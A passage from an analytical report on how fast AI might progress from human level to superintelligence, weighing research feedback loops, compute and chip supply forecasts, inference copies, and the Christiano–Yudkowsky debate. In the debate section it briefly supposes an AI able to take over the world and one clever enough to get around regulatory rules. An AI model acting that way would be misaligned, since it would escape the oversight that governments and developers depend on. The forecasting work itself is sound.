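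Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which run from about 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. If the first doubling takes four months, the formula above gives 13 months to reach the same speed-up at an *r* of 1.9 and 33 months at 1.2.

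### Experiments that need computing power

AIs doing research may produce ideas much faster than they can test them on the available chips. If a company's research workforce grows a thousandfold and its supply of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The researchers could compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. How far this works depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the pace of research eventually hits a ceiling, however many researchers are added.

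*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that would suggest that computing power and researchers can readily replace each other.

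They tested two versions of the idea:

- In the first, research needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever the size of the best models. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing power.
- In the second, research needs experiments close in size to the best models. These became more expensive as the models grew, even compared with wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

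In the first version, an explosion depends on *r* being above 1. In the second, it would require software progress to be able to accelerate without any growth in the workforce, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would not matter, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

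An elasticity of 1 would make the effect less extreme but still large. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, doubling the workforce alone makes research only 1.4 times as fast. Ten doublings at an *r* of 1.2 would then take almost 12 years instead of 25 months. At an *r* of 2, they would take 40 months instead of 13.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This certainly helps with experiments on models of a given ability. But the same algorithms improve the best models, so a company with a fixed number of chips can still run only as many experiments on the new best models as it could on the old ones. To avoid this limit, AI would have to become steadily better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models. Researchers already make such predictions, but Chan and colleagues find too little evidence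 to say how far the method can go.

Some discoveries may also need larger training runs before they are useful, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms in a month, then wait years for the chips needed to benefit from them.

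### Tasks that resist automation

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that automating most tasks might not be enough for explosive growth. When work depends on many tasks, the ones machines cannot do limit the pace of the whole. If AI could write a program in a second but people needed a week to decide which program to write, making the AI faster would save almost no time.

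Suppose AI does a share *x* of research tasks and has unlimited capacity for them. The greatest possible speed-up is:

1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

Here *s* measures how easily one research task can replace another. If *s* is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and automating 90 percent of them makes research at most ten times as fast. If *s* is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from GATE, the limit is about 370 times. Davidson's 2023 upper limit has the same form, with an exponent of 3.

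Even a 370-fold speed-up would not sustain an explosion by itself. Once research reached that limit, adding more AI workers would not speed it up further, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that require people kept shrinking.

Tadepalli works out how fast it would have to shrink. The usual models treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones, so enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates how many AI researchers the chips can run from which tasks they can do. Each has its own returns:

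- *Efficiency returns* measure how many times the AI workforce doubles when research effort to date doubles. They play the same role as *r*.
- *Capability returns* measure how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles.

Both have to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the AI systems doing research end up waiting for people to do the tasks they can't do. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but a fixed AI workforce has to be divided among them.

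Tadepalli bases the estimate of capability returns on METR's time horizons. Given how long people take on the tasks in METR's set, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

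Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49 percent produced an explosion. In another 37 percent, efficiency was the only obstacle. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Better measurements of efficiency would improve the estimate most, since none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

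The high capability returns may be misleading. METR's tasks have defined goals, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects people to remain essential for the necessary but hard-to-specify work between such tasks. At software companies, for example, many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. If Narayanan is right, AI could automate nearly every task on a list without removing the main human bottleneck.

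An older forecast shows how much a limit on the speed-up could lengthen takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long people would need for each stage if AI gave them no help and training compute stayed fixed:

| Stage | Years for people alone | Research speed-up at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25× |
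| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250× |

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the speed-up in AI research to reach 2,000-fold by the end, which compressed 118 years of work into about one. If the speed-up were capped at 25-fold, the same work would take about five years, and if it were capped at fivefold, about 24. They already allowed for some bottlenecks, expecting a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast. Their figures relied heavily on intuition, and their 80 percent range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the forecast with a newer model.

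AI may also be able to speed up only one part of building a model. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed for training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Weak links matter less if they disappear quickly. In a 2026 paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion before full automation. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

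### The time it takes to train a new model

In the simple formula, each improvement immediately speeds up the next. In reality, a company may have to train a new model before it can benefit from an improvement, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

Many models of intelligence explosions predict that AI ability would become infinite by a particular date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the prediction makes the last stages look almost instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this prediction depends on the *generation time*, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinking toward zero. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential,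 because each generation can improve ability by a larger factor than the last.

Generation times have a moderate effect on a thousandfold gain. This table adapts the earlier example so that AI researchers benefit from their discoveries only when the next generation is ready:

| *r* | No delay | New generation every 3 months | New generation every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 18 months | 24 months |
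| 1.2 | 25 months | 27 months | 36 months |

Training time therefore mostly rules out a takeoff lasting days or weeks, and is unlikely on its own to turn a one-year takeoff into a ten-year one. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. Ord expects such reductions to reach a limit eventually.

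Ord also points out that many of these models describe an efficiency explosion, in which chips run more and more AI researchers of the same ability. AI could stay near human level even as the number of these researchers grew a thousandfold. In practice, companies would also use some of the gains to train more intelligent AI, so Ord treats the efficiency models as a rough lower bound on what could happen.

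### Data and research goals that are hard to judge

AI companies may run short of useful data before they run short of ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Training AI on tasks where its answers can be checked automatically has reduced the need for human examples in mathematics and programming, and may do the same in AI research. In fields such as biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

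AI researchers may be able to produce better data themselves. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that Patel did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data improved pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, more than better designs did. The gains from data came mainly from filtering existing text and generating new text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. But Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives only a one-time boost.

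Deciding whether a measured improvement matters is a harder problem. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models research in three steps. Researchers test ideas in small experiments, try the best one at full scale, and then find out whether a better score means a better AI. This takes two kinds of judgment. *Transfer* is the ability to tell which small results will hold at full scale, and researchers can test it by running the larger experiment. *Validity* is the ability to choose measurements that reflect what people want, which is much harder to check.

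The model builds on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, in which research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both kinds of judgment improve that fast, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation per year of that progress, it arrives in February 2029.

Making one important skill improve at a sixth of the speed therefore delays TED-AI by 20 months. That would turn a takeoff of under a year into one of more than two years, still far short of a decade. However, the half-point figure is an assumption, and in the model, computing power grows by about 180 percent a year throughout. Validity could hold progress back for longer if it depends on evidence that AI companies can get only by deploying their systems across the economy.

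### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test the feedback loop before AI research is fully automated. They ask how much a one-point gain on the ECI has to raise research productivity for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips:

returns to research × ECI points gained from better software × research gained per ECI point > 1

They put the first term at 1 and the second at 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in software efficiency. The threshold is then about a 15 percent gain in research productivity per ECI point. Epoch AI estimates faster software progress, which would raise the first term to 2.1 but would also mean that each 2.7-fold improvement has added only about 3.6 points. The threshold would fall slightly, to about 13 percent.

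Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. A 9 percent gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. They think the reported speed-up is very likely too high, so the real gain per point is probably lower, but they expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more research tasks.

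The four 2026 papers describe different conditions for an explosion. Only Chan and colleagues give a calendar time for theirs, so the division between months and years here is inferred from the doubling formula.

| Paper | Explosion over months | Acceleration over years | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | *r* well above 1, with few delays from experiments, data or training | *r* only slightly above 1, or long delays | *r* below 1, or experiments that must grow with the largest training runs |
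| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability returns both well above 1 | The lower of the two just above 1 | Either one below 1 |
| Ord | Each generation takes much less time than the last, even if the gains do not grow | Each generation still takes months but brings a larger proportional gain than the last | Generation times stop falling, and proportional gains stay the same or shrink |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Each ECI point adds far more than 15 percent to research productivity | Each point adds slightly more than 15 percent | Each point adds less than 15 percent |

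"No explosion" in this table means only that software progress could not keep accelerating by itself. AI would still improve as companies added chips, and takeoff could last less than ten years.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller shortfall, since each ECI point makes research 9 percent more productive and 15 percent is needed. On their scale, Naam's estimate would mean that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent, so over 16 points AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times.

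Naam also argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep AI improving at the same pace, and that they may need better AI just to keep that pace. If so, AI could do most of the research without visibly speeding up progress, because its help would only make up for ideas getting harder to find. Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far and considers real research much harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well.

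Some of Patel's replies to other critics also apply to Naam's point about benchmarks. Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and lacks basic learning abilities. But AI research has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve these measures are often useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for general text and images. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at machine learning research to make as much progress in one year as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

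Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measurements that AI cannot game. The transformer is good evidence that a method developed for one task can help with many others, but people chose the task and recognized the method's value. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all kinds of work. AI could then far surpass people at improving training code while remaining near human level at jobs that are harder to measure.

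Patel's argument about measurable goals and Naam's argument about resources could both be right, because AI research could be easy to check and still require ever more effort for each improvement. If that effort grows as fast as the AI workforce, the length of takeoff will depend mainly on how quickly companies can add chips.

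## Growth in computing power and what happens if it weakens

Companies are adding AI chips quickly, and they are enlarging their biggest training runs faster still. These are Epoch AI's latest estimates:

| Measure | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training leading language models | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of that training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3× | 0.52 |
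| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 0.17 |
| Length of leading training runs | 1.4× | 0.15 |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from increased spending. Spending rises 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, so training compute grows slightly more than fivefold a year. If spending stopped rising, better chips would add only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

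Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Unless sales growth picks up, growth in the total stock of chips will gradually fall from 3.3-fold a year toward 2.5-fold.

The leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

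### What the chips are doing

Only a small part of this computing power trains the models that companies release. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Most research compute goes to experiments.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave Dwarkesh Patel a similar breakdown in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He said a leading company uses about 50 percent of its compute for research, 10 percent for developing its next models and 40 percent for inference. He estimated that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts of chips for about two months, and that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

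The largest training runs could keep growing for a while even if nobody installed another chip. If Anthropic moved half of 5 gigawatts to a single run, that run would have more than 12 times the power used for Mythos. At fivefold growth a year, that increase equals 19 months of growth. Running the chips for nine months instead of two would add almost another year. The company would have to give up experiments or customers to do this, and Dylan Patel thinks coordinating training across so many sites would be hard.

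### How long growth can last

Longer training runs are the easiest source of compute growth to exhaust. A company that trains one model for too long ends up using old methods and old chips, when it could have started later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and that leading models will reach that length around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

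The supply of chips may tighten at about the same time. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, splits the threefold yearly growth in computing capacity into three parts:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. AI's share of the wafers for one of the most advanced processes will rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take from phones and laptops. Growth in computing power would then fall to about 1.7-fold a year. Dwarkesh expects a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits to hold back new factories until at least 2030.

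Memory is already scarce. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only 12 percent of its advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, so a processor without enough of it sits idle much of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is a leading memory maker, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and plans to double capacity in five years, which is only about 15 percent a year. Manufacturers can make more memory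 for AI by making less for other devices, but that source of growth will also run out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast for the largest training runs. According to the report, chip production is unlikely to stop them from growing at the current rate before 2030 if investment holds up. By then, chip production could support a run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, while the current growth rate would require only 10,000 times. A single company can keep enlarging its biggest run after growth in the world's chip supply slows, because it can buy a larger share of that supply or move chips from other work.

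That run would need a lot of electricity. On current trends, the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, at least 20 times as much as the Mythos run. Today's largest data centers are only approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

Forecasts of data center power differ widely. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that the world would add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. If the capacity added from 2026 through 2028 ran around the clock, it would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA expects all the world's data centers to use about 950 in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Even at half load, the capacity added through 2028 would use more than the whole increase the IEA expects.

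But his forecast also implies a slowdown. OpenAI's computing power has grown about a third faster each year than its electricity supply. If that holds for the world's new chips, the computing power added each year would grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2029, down from 2.5-fold now.

Money is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Most lenders wanted protection, though. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on a smaller part without the guarantee. The big cloud companies are also running short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data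 centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did, and spending would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

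These limits make slower growth likely from about 2028, but none of them implies that growth will stop. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, they would still add chips every year, and each generation would be better than the last.

### Whether a halt would hold AI near human level

If software progress continued at its late-2026 pace, a halt in compute growth would not by itself keep AI near human level for a decade. A halt would have come much closer to doing so under the figures in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, where compute growth supplied 0.6 of the 1.0 orders of magnitude gained each year. Without it, 0.4 would have remained, making progress 2.5 times slower. Growth in training compute now supplies 0.7 of the 1.7 orders of magnitude gained each year, so halting it would leave 1.0 and make progress only 1.7 times slower.

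The table shows how long AI would take to cross a human range of 3 or 4.2 orders of magnitude if training compute stopped growing at once and software kept improving at the same rate. The larger figure is the estimated distance from the median professional to the best of two million.

| Software progress per year | Slowdown from the halt | Range of 3 | Range of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Davidson's older figure) | 2.5× | 7.5 years | 10.5 years |
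| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.7× | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.5× (typical of lower estimates) | 2.3× | 5.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 2× (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3× | 10 years | 14 years |

A halt in compute growth would keep AI in the narrower range for ten years only if software improved just twofold a year. That could happen, because software progress also depends on compute.

Researchers need chips for experiments, and they have had more of them every year. Suppose total research effort has been tripling annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and then stays flat because companies add neither chips nor researchers. A year of work at the new constant level adds about 1.1 times as much research as everyone had done before the halt. If *r* is returns to research, then after *t* years:

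software progress in orders of magnitude = *r* × log₁₀(1 + 1.1*t*)

Tenfold software progress a year implies an *r* of about 2.1. Software would then improve almost fivefold in the first year, but by only 2.3 orders of magnitude in ten years. Improving by 3 orders of magnitude would take about 23 years.

Software progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes that help more in larger runs: the switch to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. If only the other 12 percent continued, tenfold progress a year would shrink to about 1.3-fold. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a method discovered after a halt would still bring its full benefit at the size training runs had already reached. Companies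 would lose only the extra benefit that existing methods bring as runs grow.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties progress to compute even more tightly, using a formula in which growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would double the time it takes time horizons to double, and if compute stopped growing, so would time horizons. But the formula's ratio comes from OpenAI's record, and because compute and time horizons grew together there, that record cannot show how far software would take AI without more chips.

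Software would improve much faster if AI did the research, because better software would then add researchers without new chips. With the same *r* of 2.1, a first doubling in four months and no other limits, software would improve a thousandfold in about 13 months. With the same frozen stock of chips, AI could therefore stay in the human range for about one year if it can take over the research, or 23 years if it can't. A shortage of compute for experiments would put the time somewhere in between.

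AI can avoid the 23-year case without automating all of its own research, as long as it adds enough effort to keep the total growing. AI near human level would be able to do at least part of that work. A halt in computing growth is most likely to produce a long stay near human level if it comes early, while people still do most of the research that matters.

Slow growth in compute could also cause a long stay at human level if superintelligence needs far more chips than human-level AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical hundredfold gap that remains after allowing for better software. If available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year and human-level AI already uses all of it, closing the gap takes about 18 years. If there is already ten times as much compute as human-level AI needs, it takes about nine. At the recent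 growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, closing the full hundredfold gap takes less than four years. Better algorithms could also make the remaining gap much smaller.

### Small steps and large steps

The size of the jump in compute between models affects how many intermediate systems people see. If effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year and a company trains a new model every three months, each model has about 2.7 times the effective compute of the one before. Seven models would cover a human range of three orders of magnitude. If the company trained a new model only every 18 months, each would have about 350 times the effective compute of the one before, and the company might release only one model inside the range.

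The size of the largest data center has so far grown in fairly small steps. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and no new record in between was more than double the previous one. A doubling is only about two months of growth in effective compute. Sites planned for 2027 and 2028 would take the record from 2 million to 3.5 million and then 3.7 million.

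Models can grow in larger steps than data centers because companies choose how much of their compute to put into each training run. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may have been about five times as large as Anthropic's previous model, since it cost about five times as much to use. If Anthropic increased the training data in proportion, the run would have needed 25 times the compute, equal to about ten months of ordinary growth in effective compute. Mythos delivered about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index, but was roughly on trend according to an estimate of its ECI score. Todd thinks the two most likely explanations for the faster progress are an unusually large training run and chance, and expects that Anthropic could not repeat such a large increase with every new model.

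### Many copies at once

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the same chips can therefore run a very large number of copies, so the first human-level AI would be able to do the work of many people from the start.

Suppose Anthropic trained a human-level model on 200 megawatts of chips, the upper limit for Mythos. Dwarkesh roughly guesses that a gigawatt could support a million AI office workers, so the training chips alone could run 200,000. Todd guesses that each H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. OpenAI has about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that ratio the training chips could run 1.8 million workers. If Anthropic used all of its 5 gigawatts, it could run 5 million workers by Dwarkesh's guess and 45 million by Todd's.

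Measurements of inference speed support numbers of this size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's newest Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could have produced about 6 billion tokens (word fragments) a second on typical coding requests and 500 million on very long ones. At 35 tokens a second for each copy, that is between 14 million and 170 million copies running at once. Those chips made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

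Because of this, a gradual rise in ability can have sudden effects. A model might work well but need a person to check it every hour. A company with 10,000 employees who can each supervise ten copies can then use only 100,000 copies, however many chips it has. If the next model is slightly more reliable and needs no supervision, the company can use millions. The two models might differ by only a few points on the ECI, but the useful workforce would grow at least tenfold.

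The jump would be smaller if the first human-level system needed much more computing power to run. Companies may first reach human level with a system that makes up for less training by thinking for a very long time. If it used 100 times as much computing power as the estimates above assume, the 200 megawatts would run only 2,000 to 18,000 workers. That number would then grow over months or years as companies made the system more efficient.

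### Unused capacity

A *compute overhang* is installed computing power that developers could immediately use to train or run better AI. It can make a new idea produce a sudden gain, because developers can apply a powerful method at full scale as soon as they know how. If chips are scarce when researchers discover the method, its use spreads as factories make more.

Few chips were idle in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while several indicators of demand grow about tenfold. According to Todd, the price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent in a few months, after years of falling by about that much annually.

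But busy chips can still form an overhang if their owners could put them to better use. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the compute elsewhere went to recommending videos, choosing advertisements or running weaker models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most compute went to running experiments or serving customers. A new method that made AI much more valuable would give companies a reason to move chips away from all of these uses. Dwarkesh calculates that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about 15 times the market price in 2026 and more than most advertising systems could earn from the chip.

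A method that let models run on much less computing power would also create an overhang on the chips already running AI. A deliberate pause could create one too, if companies kept adding chips while they held back stronger models.

A slowdown in chip growth after 2028 could make AI progress slower on average and less even. Companies would gain less from regular increases in the size of their training runs and rely more on new methods, which arrive irregularly. By then they would also be able to use each new method on many more chips.

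## Whether abilities rise smoothly or in jumps

A new method that companies could apply to all their chips at once might make AI much better in a single step. One of the oldest disputes about takeoff is whether to expect such a step near human level. If the step were as large as the whole range of human ability, AI would pass through that range in one release, however slow earlier progress had been.

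### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree

Christiano's case for gradual progress starts from the claim that before developers build any very powerful AI, they will build a slightly worse version. Yudkowsky agreed with this in their 2021 exchange, but he thinks it proves little because the worse version may be useless. For example, the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew slightly more slowly, and nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

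Christiano also claims that the worse version would be valuable enough for someone to build and sell. If it makes sense to spend $10 billion on AI that could take over the world, it almost certainly made sense to spend $5 billion six months earlier on AI that could only transform it, because that AI would earn enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky objects that regulation blocks most of those profits. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so AI that was somewhat better at designing vaccines would change little, while AI clever enough to get around the rules could change everything. Christiano replies that factories, robots, solar panels and chips could still be improved a lot, and that at least some governments would allow it.

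Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether competition prevents jumps. Christiano thinks AlphaGo improved so abruptly on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thinks even this jump was worth only a few years of progress, and that an industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research would already have found the easy gains. Yudkowsky points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was far better than specialists expected even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. He also argues that an AI project can fail until somebody supplies one missing technique. Christiano agrees that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he doesn't think it happens to the leading ones.

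The disagreement that matters most for the length of takeoff is about AI improving itself. Christiano expects AI to take over AI research from people when it can do the work about as fast as they can. If people take a year to double AI's ability, AI would take over when it also needs about a year, and the next doublings might take six months and then three. AI could take over when it was already able to double its ability in ten seconds only if no earlier system could do it in a month.

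Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A tiny change in the reactor can make this difference. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might likewise come only a month or an hour before AI that is great at it.

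This comparison explains how a runaway process can start abruptly, but its speed after that depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1,001 new neutrons for every 1,000, doubling takes 693 generations. That is less than a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 173 years if it lasts three months, as some training runs do. AI that had only just passed the threshold would therefore improve slowly at first, unless its generations were very short or each one brought a large gain.

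Christiano does accept one way takeoff could be sudden. People might be unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day start using it.

### Human evolution

Human evolution is Yudkowsky's main example of small changes with an abrupt result. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people can also design nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but can't design power stations at all.

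Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that things nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, he argues, so if general intelligence helps, they will look for it early and accept a weak form of it. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why AI *could* develop differently but is far from showing that it will. He argues that because humans exist, at least one small change to a mind must unlock many skills at once, and AI developers might find it too. The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* takes a middle position, that evolution provides little evidence about AI but slightly favors sudden change.

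Gradualists can also argue from evolution. Evolution generally keeps changes that help right away, so each part of the brain's method was probably useful when it first appeared, and a half-finished copy of that method should work to some extent. However, engineers copying a finished machine may assemble its parts in a different order. A copied steam engine, for example, might not move at all until they fit the last valve.

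The years since 2021 have gone more as Christiano expected. He predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones each year, and would greatly speed up programming long before any takeover. Yudkowsky said he would not be much surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of late 2026, METR's time horizons rose from a few minutes to about a week through a long series of models. This steady progress supports Christiano's view more, because he predicted it and Yudkowsky only allowed for it. It is only moderate evidence against Yudkowsky, though, since his threshold could still lie ahead.

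### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for jumps in past technologies and measured each by how many years of ordinary progress it skipped. If the world's longest bridge span had been growing by two metres a year, for example, a new bridge that beat the record by 60 metres would be a 30-year jump. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate", longer ones "large", and both kinds "substantial". It called a jump "robust" if the jump clearly broke with the past trend.

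| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Case studies | 21 |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Substantial jumps | 88, of which 39 were large |
| Events that caused them | 63 |
| Events that caused a large, robust jump | 10 |

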